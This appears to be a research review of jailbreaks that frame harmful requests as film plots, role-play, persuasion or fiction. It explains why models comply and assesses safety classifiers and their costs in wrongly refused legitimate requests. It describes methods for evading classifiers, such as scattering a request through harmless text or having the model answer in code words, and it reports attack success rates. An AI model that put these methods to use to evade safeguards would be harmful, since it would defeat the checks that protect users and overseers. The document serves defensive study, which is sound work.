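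An overly strict judge should inflate the scores both with and without the insertion, so strictness alone wouldn't hide a benefit from the insertion. It could hide one if the insertion changed the style of the answers, for example by making them follow the film more closely. Nguyen and colleagues' results with a science-fiction scenario suggest that automated judges can disagree badly about answers written as stories.

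Das and colleagues note that the harmful answers stayed within the context of the film, which would make them look innocuous to a reviewer at first. They present this as an advantage for the attacker, but some of these answers may really be innocuous, such as a retelling of the plot in numbered steps. The judge would need to distinguish a retelling from a usable plan. A high score also doesn't establish that an answer would help a wrongdoer.

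The larger study includes only one pair of examples of a prompt with and without its insertion. The answer to the prompt with the insertion scored 5 but looks harmless, and the insertion is a jumble of words rather than a readable sentence. One pair isn't enough to tell how common either problem is, but it is a poor illustration of a human-readable attack that produces a harmful answer.

### Nobody tested whether the prompts are hard to detect

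The case for worrying about these prompts depends on their being hard to detect, but neither study seems to have run its prompts through a perplexity filter or a safety classifier. The human raters scored answers rather than prompts, so their ratings don't measure whether a moderator would notice the prompts.

A perplexity filter would probably pass most of the prompts in which the inserted text is a fluent sentence. It might catch some of those in which the inserted text is jumbled, since a one-sentence film summary adds little ordinary text to mask it. A person who read the whole prompt would still see the explicit request for help with a crime.

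The studies also don't test the effect of the situational context itself. The control group omits the insertion but keeps the film. To test the film's effect, the researchers would have to name the crime directly, because the request refers to the plot and makes no sense without it. They would then compare this plain request with the film version, on the same model and with the same number of attempts. Without that comparison, the tables don't show whether the film made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer, less likely, or neither.

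### Social media, publication and retellings

The researchers queried the models directly rather than through a social media platform. They reached the commercial models through a developer interface, so the prompts never passed through a platform's own instructions, moderation or usage limits. The concern about social media seems to have become more prominent over time. Das and colleagues don't mention it in the December 2024 abstract, but they raise it near the start of the 2025 revision's abstract. The concern is a reason to study the prompts, but the experiments don't measure the risk on social media.

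In the first paper, Das and colleagues also acknowledge that the success rate would need to improve for what were then the latest models, such as Claude 3. They warn that companies keep updating their commercial models, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer one day may not get one the next. This happened with a prompt they had tested by hand early in the project. It may therefore be impossible to repeat the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests on the same versions. The downloadable models don't have this problem, and a larger control group on those would be cheap to run.

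The larger study does not seem to have a peer-reviewed version, a published replication or a published reply. The university repository entry for Das and colleagues lists it as a preprint without a journal citation, but that entry dates from January 2025 and would not show a later publication.

Commercial summaries have claimed more than the studies found. Toloka's *Adversarial prompting in large language models*, an article from a supplier of AI training data, says the film prompts "bypassed filters", though neither study reports testing whether they did. It also classifies them as prompt injection, even though the user writes the whole prompt. Promptfoo's *Contextual Adversarial Prompts*, a vulnerability database entry from a maker of AI testing tools, lists 19 models as evaluated in the research, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the larger study did not attack.

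## Why would a story or a situation change what a model is willing to say?

The film-plot studies never compared a request with and without its film, so they can't explain why a film would matter. Other researchers have made such comparisons with role-play, persuasion and fiction, and there are four main explanations for what they found, more than one of which can be true. First, the training that makes a model helpful may conflict with the training that makes it refuse, or refusal training may include too few stories. Second, a story may change the first few words of an answer, and refusal seems to depend on those words. Third, a model may detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse. Fourth, many such requests are ambiguous, so answering them is often right.

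### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. If a user asks for a realistic scene in which a criminal explains his work, the model can't refuse without breaking off the scene and disobeying the instruction. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns from far more varied text than its refusal training covers. For instance, it may be able to follow a request written as a film script without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

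Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what the training rewards. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, the training maximised roughly

$$\text{human preference} - \beta \times \text{change from the earlier model} + \gamma \times \text{fit to ordinary text},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. A refusal can score well on preference and still lose on the other two terms if the prompt makes some other continuation much more natural. A larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict.

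Wei and colleagues tested whether following instructions can compete with refusing, using 32 requests drawn from developers' own safety tests. One attack gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and it got on-topic answers to 25% of the requests. Reversing the rules produced none, so the effect depended on what the instructions said, not just on there being instructions. This result supports the idea, but the attack was not a story. The researchers also describe their confirmation as indirect because they couldn't inspect how the companies had trained the models.

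Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Of four popular role-play jailbreaks, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of the requests. Against GPT-4, the most effective of the four worked on 75%. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack in the study succeeded against Claude. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, because training on role-play should help with role-play and little else. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse that format whether or not the request was harmful.

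*Jailbroken* is still the usual starting point, but its two failure modes remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood". The two are also hard to tell apart. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives, but such a claim could equally work because refusal training included few academic-sounding requests. Training a model to refuse more harmful stories could help separate the two explanations. If the problem is gaps in refusal training, a model trained on enough of these stories should refuse new ones. If the problem is competing objectives, each new story would still make the model somewhat less likely to refuse.

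### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal training may change little beyond the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They gave 330 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model, which began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. They then had the base version of the same model continue from the opening words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

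This gives training an easy shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training makes the first factor tiny, the product is tiny too, even if the second factor hasn't changed. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

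A story plausibly has a similar effect, because a script or chapter rarely opens with an apology. The model would start with description or dialogue, and shallow refusal training would have little influence on what came next. If so, training that also affects later parts of the answer should help protect against stories. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The model then continued the supplied openings harmfully less than 5% of the time, and the success rate of a suffix attack on one benchmark fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Neither attack involves a story, so the result is only suggestive. The protection could be weaker against stories, since a harmful passage in a story may not look much like the harmful answers in the training examples.

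How shallow the refusal is also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on a method that trains a model in stages. On average across three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. So shallow alignment seems to be a result of current training methods rather than a permanent property of language models.

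### Registering harm without refusing

A model could answer a harmful request because its internal state doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but that representation doesn't lead to a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer. A few formatting tokens between the two mark the end of the user's turn.

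At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. The states for harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. Just before the answer, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Removing the formatting tokens lowered the refusal rate, from 96% to 58.9% in the Llama 3 model.

This could be mere correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also edited the states. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the state of a harmless request in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Both edits should have had the same effect if the two directions represented the same thing, so the difference is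 good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are at least partly separate in these models.

Zhao and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that had worked. With adversarial suffixes, the harm signal stayed on the harmful side in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, so the suffixes mostly affected refusal. With persuasive rewrites of a request, it stayed there in only 42% to 75% of cases. Persuasion therefore seems to work sometimes by making the request register as harmless and sometimes by weakening only the refusal. Ready-made jailbreak templates left the signal intact on both Llama models but in only about half of cases on Qwen2. The percentages depend on the cut-off between harmful and harmless, and they acknowledge that the one they chose may not be the best.

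A newer experiment tests role-play directly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and format, and gave both to four open models with and without role-play around them. Let $r$ be the average difference between the model's internal states for the harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with it. Their score is

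$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the original difference survives the role-play at full strength, and a score near 0 means that almost none of it does.

When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the harm score in the later layers of three of the models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer began. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score at the start of its response was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The harm signal is therefore present when the model reads the request, but much of it has faded by the time the model starts to answer.

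Chowdhury and colleagues also restored refusals by adding the lost difference back, and in some settings this worked for every request. They tested this edit on the same requests they had used to calculate it, but related edits also reduced harmful answers to requests they had set aside. However, one of these edits raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything has not restored its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers describe the fading signal as a pattern and don't claim to have found the mechanism. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, similarly caution that the distinct internal patterns they found for jailbreaks don't by themselves show what causes a model to comply.

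The same split sometimes appears in models' written reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) is named for cases in which a model's reasoning clearly identifies a request as harmful and then justifies answering it. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful reasoning, has one category for interpreting the user's intent charitably in order to comply, and another for adopting a persona. This is weaker evidence than the internal edits, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

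### The scene and the instructions around it

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured which parts of a role-play prompt matter. They divided their prompts into a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the form of the answer, and tested all eight combinations. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to one that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to a prompt that had both raised it by another 12.4 points. On average, the scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present.

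This comes closest to the comparison missing from the film-plot studies. It suggests that situational context can matter a great deal, but that a scene works largely by making instructions about what to write more effective. The film-plot prompts have no separate part for such instructions, so their scenes may have much less effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the role-play prompts used professional settings such as historical analysis rather than film plots.

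The researchers looked for what the scenario changes inside one Llama model and found a small group of components with a large influence. They suspected that these components distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Copying the components' output from an "act out" prompt into an "analyse" prompt reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying their output between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction also changed the results, so the components may respond to wording as much as to that distinction.

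### Persuasion

A story can give a model a reason to comply, as persuasion does. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of persuasion techniques from decades of social science and automatically rewrote harmful requests to use them. They reported success rates of over 92% on a small Llama 2 chat model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models differ in what persuades them. The researchers used seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority, scarcity and shared identity (which he calls unity). An uncensored language model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests once for each principle, and the researchers sent the rewrites to six open models. They counted a request as a success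 if any of its seven rewrites worked, but they sent the plain request only once. The last column below shows the expected success rate if the plain request were sent seven times and each try had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | One plain request | Best of seven rewrites | Seven plain tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
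| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

The calculated figures are upper limits on the effect of repetition alone, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the rewrites exceeded those limits, so the persuasion, or something else about the rewriting, had an effect. For the other three models, repetition alone might explain the whole gain. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe the gains as 56% to 97%, but they calculated these percentages by dividing each gain by the higher of the two rates. In percentage points, the gains were about 26 to 52.

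Many of the answers also contained little harmful information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.011 to 0.072 for Llama 2 and from 0.011 to 0.106 for Phi-4. Some of the rewrites may have succeeded by getting a vague answer on the right subject.

The models differed in which principles worked best. Authority ranked first for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last for Llama 3, while DeepSeek-R1 responded most to unity. Reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, came last for five of the six. The researchers call these rankings persuasive fingerprints and suggest that models respond to persuasion because they learned from text written by people, but the experiment measured only which rewrites worked. One language model wrote all the rewrites, and it may have been better at appealing to authority than at offering favours. That could explain why reciprocity did badly with almost every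 model, but not why authority ranked first for two models and last for another.

### A test of narrative framing

In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) tested fiction more directly than the film-plot studies did. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a harmful request into a creative or professional task, such as writing part of a screenplay or designing a game. All 529 training examples had already worked on his main target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. He then tested the trained model on 200 new requests, with one attempt at each. Human raters judged most of the answers, and another language model helped with the roughly 15% they found unclear.

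The framed requests succeeded 81.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 1.5% for the plain requests. Each request got a single attempt, so repetition can't explain the difference. The same framed requests succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama 3 figure includes answers that a safety filter removed after the model had written them, so it overstates how often a user would normally be left with an answer.

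A less prominent result may be better evidence about stories in general. When an ordinary language model reframed the requests without special training, 12.0% succeeded, which is eight times the rate for plain requests but far below the 81.0% achieved with training. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from learning which frames work on GPT-OSS-20B rather than from merely having a frame. However, the untrained model may have written weak frames or declined to write some, in which case 12.0% underestimates what a competent human writer could achieve.

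Ntais suggests that a creative frame makes the model put narrative realism ahead of its safety rules, which is a version of competing objectives. This may well be right, but the experiment measured success rates, not what the model prioritised. The results would look much the same if refusal training had included too few screenplays, or if the frames had only changed how the answers began.

The success rate also varied by subject, but differently for each model. On GPT-OSS-20B it was 93% for cybersecurity and 56% for physical harm, while on Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 25% for cybersecurity and 41% for physical harm. These differences probably depend more on what each developer trained its model to refuse than on any general property of stories, such as working best for requests with many legitimate uses.

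### When the request is ambiguous

Novelists, teachers and content moderators all have good reasons to ask about crime, and a model usually can't check who is asking. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask how a fictional poisoner avoids suspicion intends to poison someone. Refusing them all would turn away 999 honest users to stop one, who could probably rephrase the question anyway. Answering is the right policy for nearly everyone who sends that text, so a model's answer doesn't show that its safety training is faulty.

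Ambiguity is a good explanation of why models engage with dark stories at all, but not of why they would supply working instructions. A novelist's scene can convince readers without a procedure that would work in real life. Ambiguity also can't explain why models answer the film-plot prompts, which openly ask for help with a real crime.

Models don't seem to account for intent very consistently either. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares versions of the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious purposes. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across these versions, and minor paraphrases could change whether they complied. If a model were responding to the likely purpose of a request, rephrasing alone shouldn't change its answer.

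Some supposed jailbreaks may succeed because the model would have answered anyway. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and got substantive guidance on surveillance for 40 of 55 jailbreak prompts and 33 of 55 plain requests with no disguise. The two sets covered different scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the jailbreaks. Some surveillance requests, such as one for a facial recognition system, could be ordinary technical work.

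One way to handle ambiguous requests is to judge the answer rather than guess the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, penalizing answers according to how harmful they are. A novelist and a poisoner who asked for the same poisoning scene would then both get it without the usable details. OpenAI reports that, compared with its earlier model o3, this improved safety on dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) and made the remaining failures less severe. These are the developer's own results, but the approach makes sense for stories, because a story changes the apparent purpose of a request more easily than it changes what instructions would let someone do.

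Stricter training can make models worse at fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models play villains less faithfully than good characters, and do worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation. It attributes this to safety training. That seems likely, although training a model to be pleasant, even for reasons unrelated to safety, could have a similar effect.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

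The expected effect of model size depends on the explanation. Competing objectives should persist as models grow, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, since a more capable model can follow more kinds of text that its refusal training doesn't cover. If ambiguity is the main cause, more capable models should do better, because they can write a convincing scene while leaving out the dangerous details. Shallow alignment depends on the training method and implies no clear effect of size.

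Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. Requests written in an encoding called Base64 succeeded 3% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them, and 34% with GPT-4. But three popular role-play jailbreaks succeeded on 97%, 97% and 78% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on 75%, 50% and 53% with GPT-4. Stories are probably more like role-play than like Base64, because even weak chat models can follow a story and so are already exposed to this kind of attack.

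Zeng and colleagues reported that more advanced models were instead more susceptible to persuasion, "possibly due to their enhanced understanding of persuasion". The 2025 persuasion study shows no such trend. Attacks succeeded most often against Vicuna, an early and fairly weak model, but DeepSeek-R1 came second and is far more capable than Llama 2, which had the lowest rate. In the narrative-framing study, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-OSS-20B, partly because GPT-4's code lacked enough detail to be useful, which is weak evidence of better safety training.

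None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, because developers also change the refusal training from one model to the next. GPT-4 had much more safety training than GPT-3.5, which could easily explain why it resists role-play better. Separating the two effects would require giving models of several sizes the same refusal training and testing each request with and without its story.

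## Why do safety classifiers miss readable prompts, and which defences catch them?

A model may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, so developers also use safety classifiers, which work whether or not the model refuses. These catch many attacks that pass a perplexity filter. But when a prompt places a request in a situational context, a classifier that checks only the prompt can have little evidence of what the user wants. The defences with the best test results check the answer as well as the prompt. Most of those tests used suffixes, coded language or questions about weapons rather than stories, so we can only estimate how well the same defences would stop a prompt written as a story.

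### How a classifier reaches a verdict

A developer begins with a list of categories to detect, such as violence or fraud. The classifier gives each text a score for every category, and a threshold turns the scores into a decision. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, set out these steps for a small classifier made by their company, Fastino Labs. GLiGuard reads a text together with the names of 14 categories of harm and converts the raw score $s$ for each category into a probability:

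$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. A category applies if its probability is at least 50%. GLiGuard also classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe overall, and it treats the prompt as unsafe if either that classification is unsafe or any harm category applies.

GLiGuard can also label 11 jailbreak strategies, but Zaratiana and colleagues left those labels out of their final rule because the rule did best on average without them. This may be because a prompt can look like a jailbreak without asking for anything harmful.

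The threshold determines the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a classifier gives a novelist's murder scene a 42% probability of being harmful and a disguised request for help with a murder 45%. A threshold of 50% passes both, and a threshold of 40% blocks both. A threshold between 42% and 45% would separate them, but no one could choose it without knowing in advance which prompt was harmful, and the next pair would probably need a different threshold.

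Many other classifiers, including Llama Guard, are language models that write their verdict as text. This makes them flexible, but it also means an attack can affect the classifier itself. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers and found that two sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict.

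### What a story hides from a classifier

A safety classifier assigns one label to a whole text, and when a prompt is written as a story, most of its words are harmless. A classifier can learn to react to a single sentence, unlike a perplexity filter, which can miss nonsense because it averages over the text. But if most of the long fictional texts in the classifier's training data were harmless, it will probably treat length and fiction as signs of safety.

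Intent is a harder problem, because even a very capable classifier can't tell a screenwriter from a poisoner if both send the same text. The harm may also depend on the response, which the model hasn't written when the classifier checks the prompt. If a user asks for a scene in which a chemist explains her work to an apprentice, the model could write a tense conversation or a working procedure.

The film-plot prompts have fewer of these advantages because they make their request explicitly. A good classifier with a suitable category would probably catch many of them, but this seems to be untested.

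Filtering prompts for suspicious words is a poor alternative because it would also make harmless conversations difficult, such as one about a war film. Hong and colleagues tested a crude filter that removes listed words such as "bomb" and "kill" from prompts. With the filter, the share of requirements that six models met on one set of harmless writing and reasoning tasks fell by 86 percentage points.

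### Open classifiers and unfamiliar framings

Classifiers can do well on published jailbreaks and badly on new ones. In Young's tests, the most accurate classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Like stories, these framings describe a circumstance that makes a request look legitimate.

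The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the public prompts included hundreds of harmless ones and all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. By Young's totals, however, Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts, and it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The real drop is therefore still very large. (The exact figures deserve some caution, since the sources listed for the test set add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the stated 1,445.)

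Young suspects that the classifiers had seen many of the public prompts during training. The unfamiliar framings could also have been inherently harder to classify, and the test can't separate these explanations. One of IBM's classifiers lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, so a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's is not inevitable.

In Young's test, three classifiers in the Llama Guard family correctly passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. The low catch rate may partly be due to a disagreement about what counts as harmful. About three quarters of the prompts Young wanted blocked came from jailbreak collections, and some jailbreaks contain only a role-play set-up with a gap for the user's request. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and a set-up without a request may contain none.

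A newer classifier, LR-Guard, did much better on WildJailbreak, a public collection of artificial jailbreaks that includes many role-play and fictional framings. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that it missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise harmful requests inside familiar kinds of framing. But LR-Guard's training data came from the same institute as WildJailbreak and probably contained similar prompts. The WildJailbreak prompts are also older than LR-Guard, so nobody wrote them to get past it.

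### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose a platform's model receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are adversarial. A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts would raise 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

More generally, let $b$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $c$ the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

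$$\frac{cb}{cb + f(1-b)}.$$

When attacks are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false-alarm rate $f$ than on the catch rate $c$. Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to only 9%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

This problem can be hard to see in benchmark results. On WildJailbreak, 99% of LR-Guard's flags were correct, but only because the collection contains more than nine harmful prompts for every harmless one. On the imaginary platform, the same error rates would produce 967 correct flags and about 90,400 false ones, so only about 1% would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks and ordinary messages should be easier to classify. Still, a platform can't learn its false-alarm rate from a benchmark made mostly of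 attacks.

If the platform blocks whatever the classifier flags, it will turn away nearly 10,000 honest messages a day. Crime novelists, history teachers and people who moderate violent posts will be refused much more often than people asking for recipes. If human reviewers check the flags instead, at one minute each, they will need about 180 hours a day per million prompts. Either way, 100 attacks get through, and the attackers behind the other 900 can try again. If each try independently has a 90% chance of being caught, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting past the classifier within seven tries.

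A low-compute classifier is better used to select prompts for a more compute-intensive check. If a second classifier also caught 90% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, the prompts flagged by both would include 810 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so about 89% of the flags would be correct. In practice, both classifiers will often misclassify the same murder scene, so the improvement would be smaller. Combining checks that rely on different evidence should help more than repeating the same check.

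### Reading the prompt, the answer, or both

A classifier that checks the prompt can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. Checking the answer instead lets the classifier look for harmful content directly. This should help with stories, because the same prompt could produce either a vague heist scene or a usable robbery plan.

Li and Liu tested this kind of defence by running Llama Guard 3 on the answers their suffix attacks had obtained from 13 open models.

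| Attack, best of eight suffixes | Success without Llama Guard 3 | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 6.1% |
| Nonsensical optimised suffixes | 64.7% | 8.5% |
| Fluent suffixes | 76.9% | 17.5% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked roughly the same share of answers for all three attacks (52% to 56%), so it apparently responded to the answer's content rather than the suffix's style. Fluency helps an attacker get past a perplexity filter, but it gave no advantage against Llama Guard 3. The fluent suffixes probably kept the highest success rate because different suffixes worked on different requests, which gave the attacker more varied tries.

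However, none of these attacks used a story. When an attack uses a suffix, the answer usually looks like direct instructions, which should be the easiest form for an answer classifier to detect. A story could hide the same instructions in dialogue. The attacks also weren't designed to get past Llama Guard 3, and an attacker who knew about it could try to make the model write in a less recognisable form.

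*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that evade safety classifiers. One scatters a harmful request through harmless text, so that a classifier checking the prompt misses it. The other has the model reply in metaphors or code words that make sense only to someone who has also read the prompt, so that a classifier checking the answer doesn't flag it.

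An attacker who gets past the classifiers with this kind of disguise may get a less reliable answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that scattered and disguised text, and to 49% under another. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The natural defence is a joint classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. For a story, it could detect both a request for unusual technical precision and dialogue that supplies it. Cunningham and colleagues compared a joint classifier with an older pair of classifiers that checked the prompt and the answer separately. They counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at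 least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the joint one.

The rate of serious jailbreaks per query was about half as high with the joint classifier. But even if the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding so few serious jailbreaks in the joint system. The systems also protected different Claude models. I find the reasoning for joint classifiers more convincing than this comparison.

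Another defence, back-translation, reconstructs the request from the model's response, which could remove misleading framing. In Hong and colleagues' tests on six models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.6%. But accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 percentage points, so the version they tested would be useless in an ordinary chatbot.

### Constitutional Classifiers under sustained attack

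Anthropic has tested its classifiers against people who were paid to break them, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with written rules (a "constitution") for what content to allow and what to block. A language model used these rules to write harmful and harmless examples. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score at every token, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

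The team invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, for a reward of up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was built and could resubmit after learning which answers had counted. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants tried many tactics, including role-play scenarios, but the most successful submissions mainly used harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers that happened to score well with the automated judge.

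However, the prototype refused so often that it would have blocked about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The test therefore showed that strong protection was possible, but not that it was practical.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version aimed only at chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, or about 19 out of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the team applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

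A classifier with rules broad enough to cover the film-plot prompts would probably refuse more honest requests than one limited to weapons of mass destruction, because many people write stories about murder, robbery and fraud, while few have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent.

The team also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different defences switched on. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to defeat the classifiers, often changing the question so much that even an unprotected model revealed little harmful information. Safety training therefore looks less effective here than it would against ordinary requests, and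 the classifiers' results are more impressive because the prompts were written to defeat them.

Cunningham and colleagues' later systems mostly aimed to provide similar protection with less compute. The first row below shows a later version of the 2025 design.

| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
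| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small joint classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Internal detector, then a joint classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system checks the model's internal activity first and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that needs more compute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. If it refused 0.05% of harmless prompts on the imaginary platform, that would be about 500 a day instead of 9,990. If it also caught 90% of attacks, about 64% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

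The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. If the last system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, testers would find between three and four serious jailbreaks on average in that many queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reward structure and test questions also changed between rounds.

Expert testers outside the paid programme have found universal jailbreaks for at least one of the newer systems, the one with a small and a large joint classifier, although this took them substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody in the programme had found one. So these classifiers seem to make attacks much harder but not impossible. That could be enough to stop a casual user with a film plot, if the classifier covered the subject. They protect less well against a determined group, especially if one member can find a jailbreak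 and share it.

### Detecting harm from the model's internal activity

Role-play can weaken the link between a model's internal signal of harm and its refusal, so a detector that uses the signal directly might catch prompts that the model would otherwise answer. The detector might fail more often on prompts that use persuasion, which sometimes makes the model represent the request as harmless.

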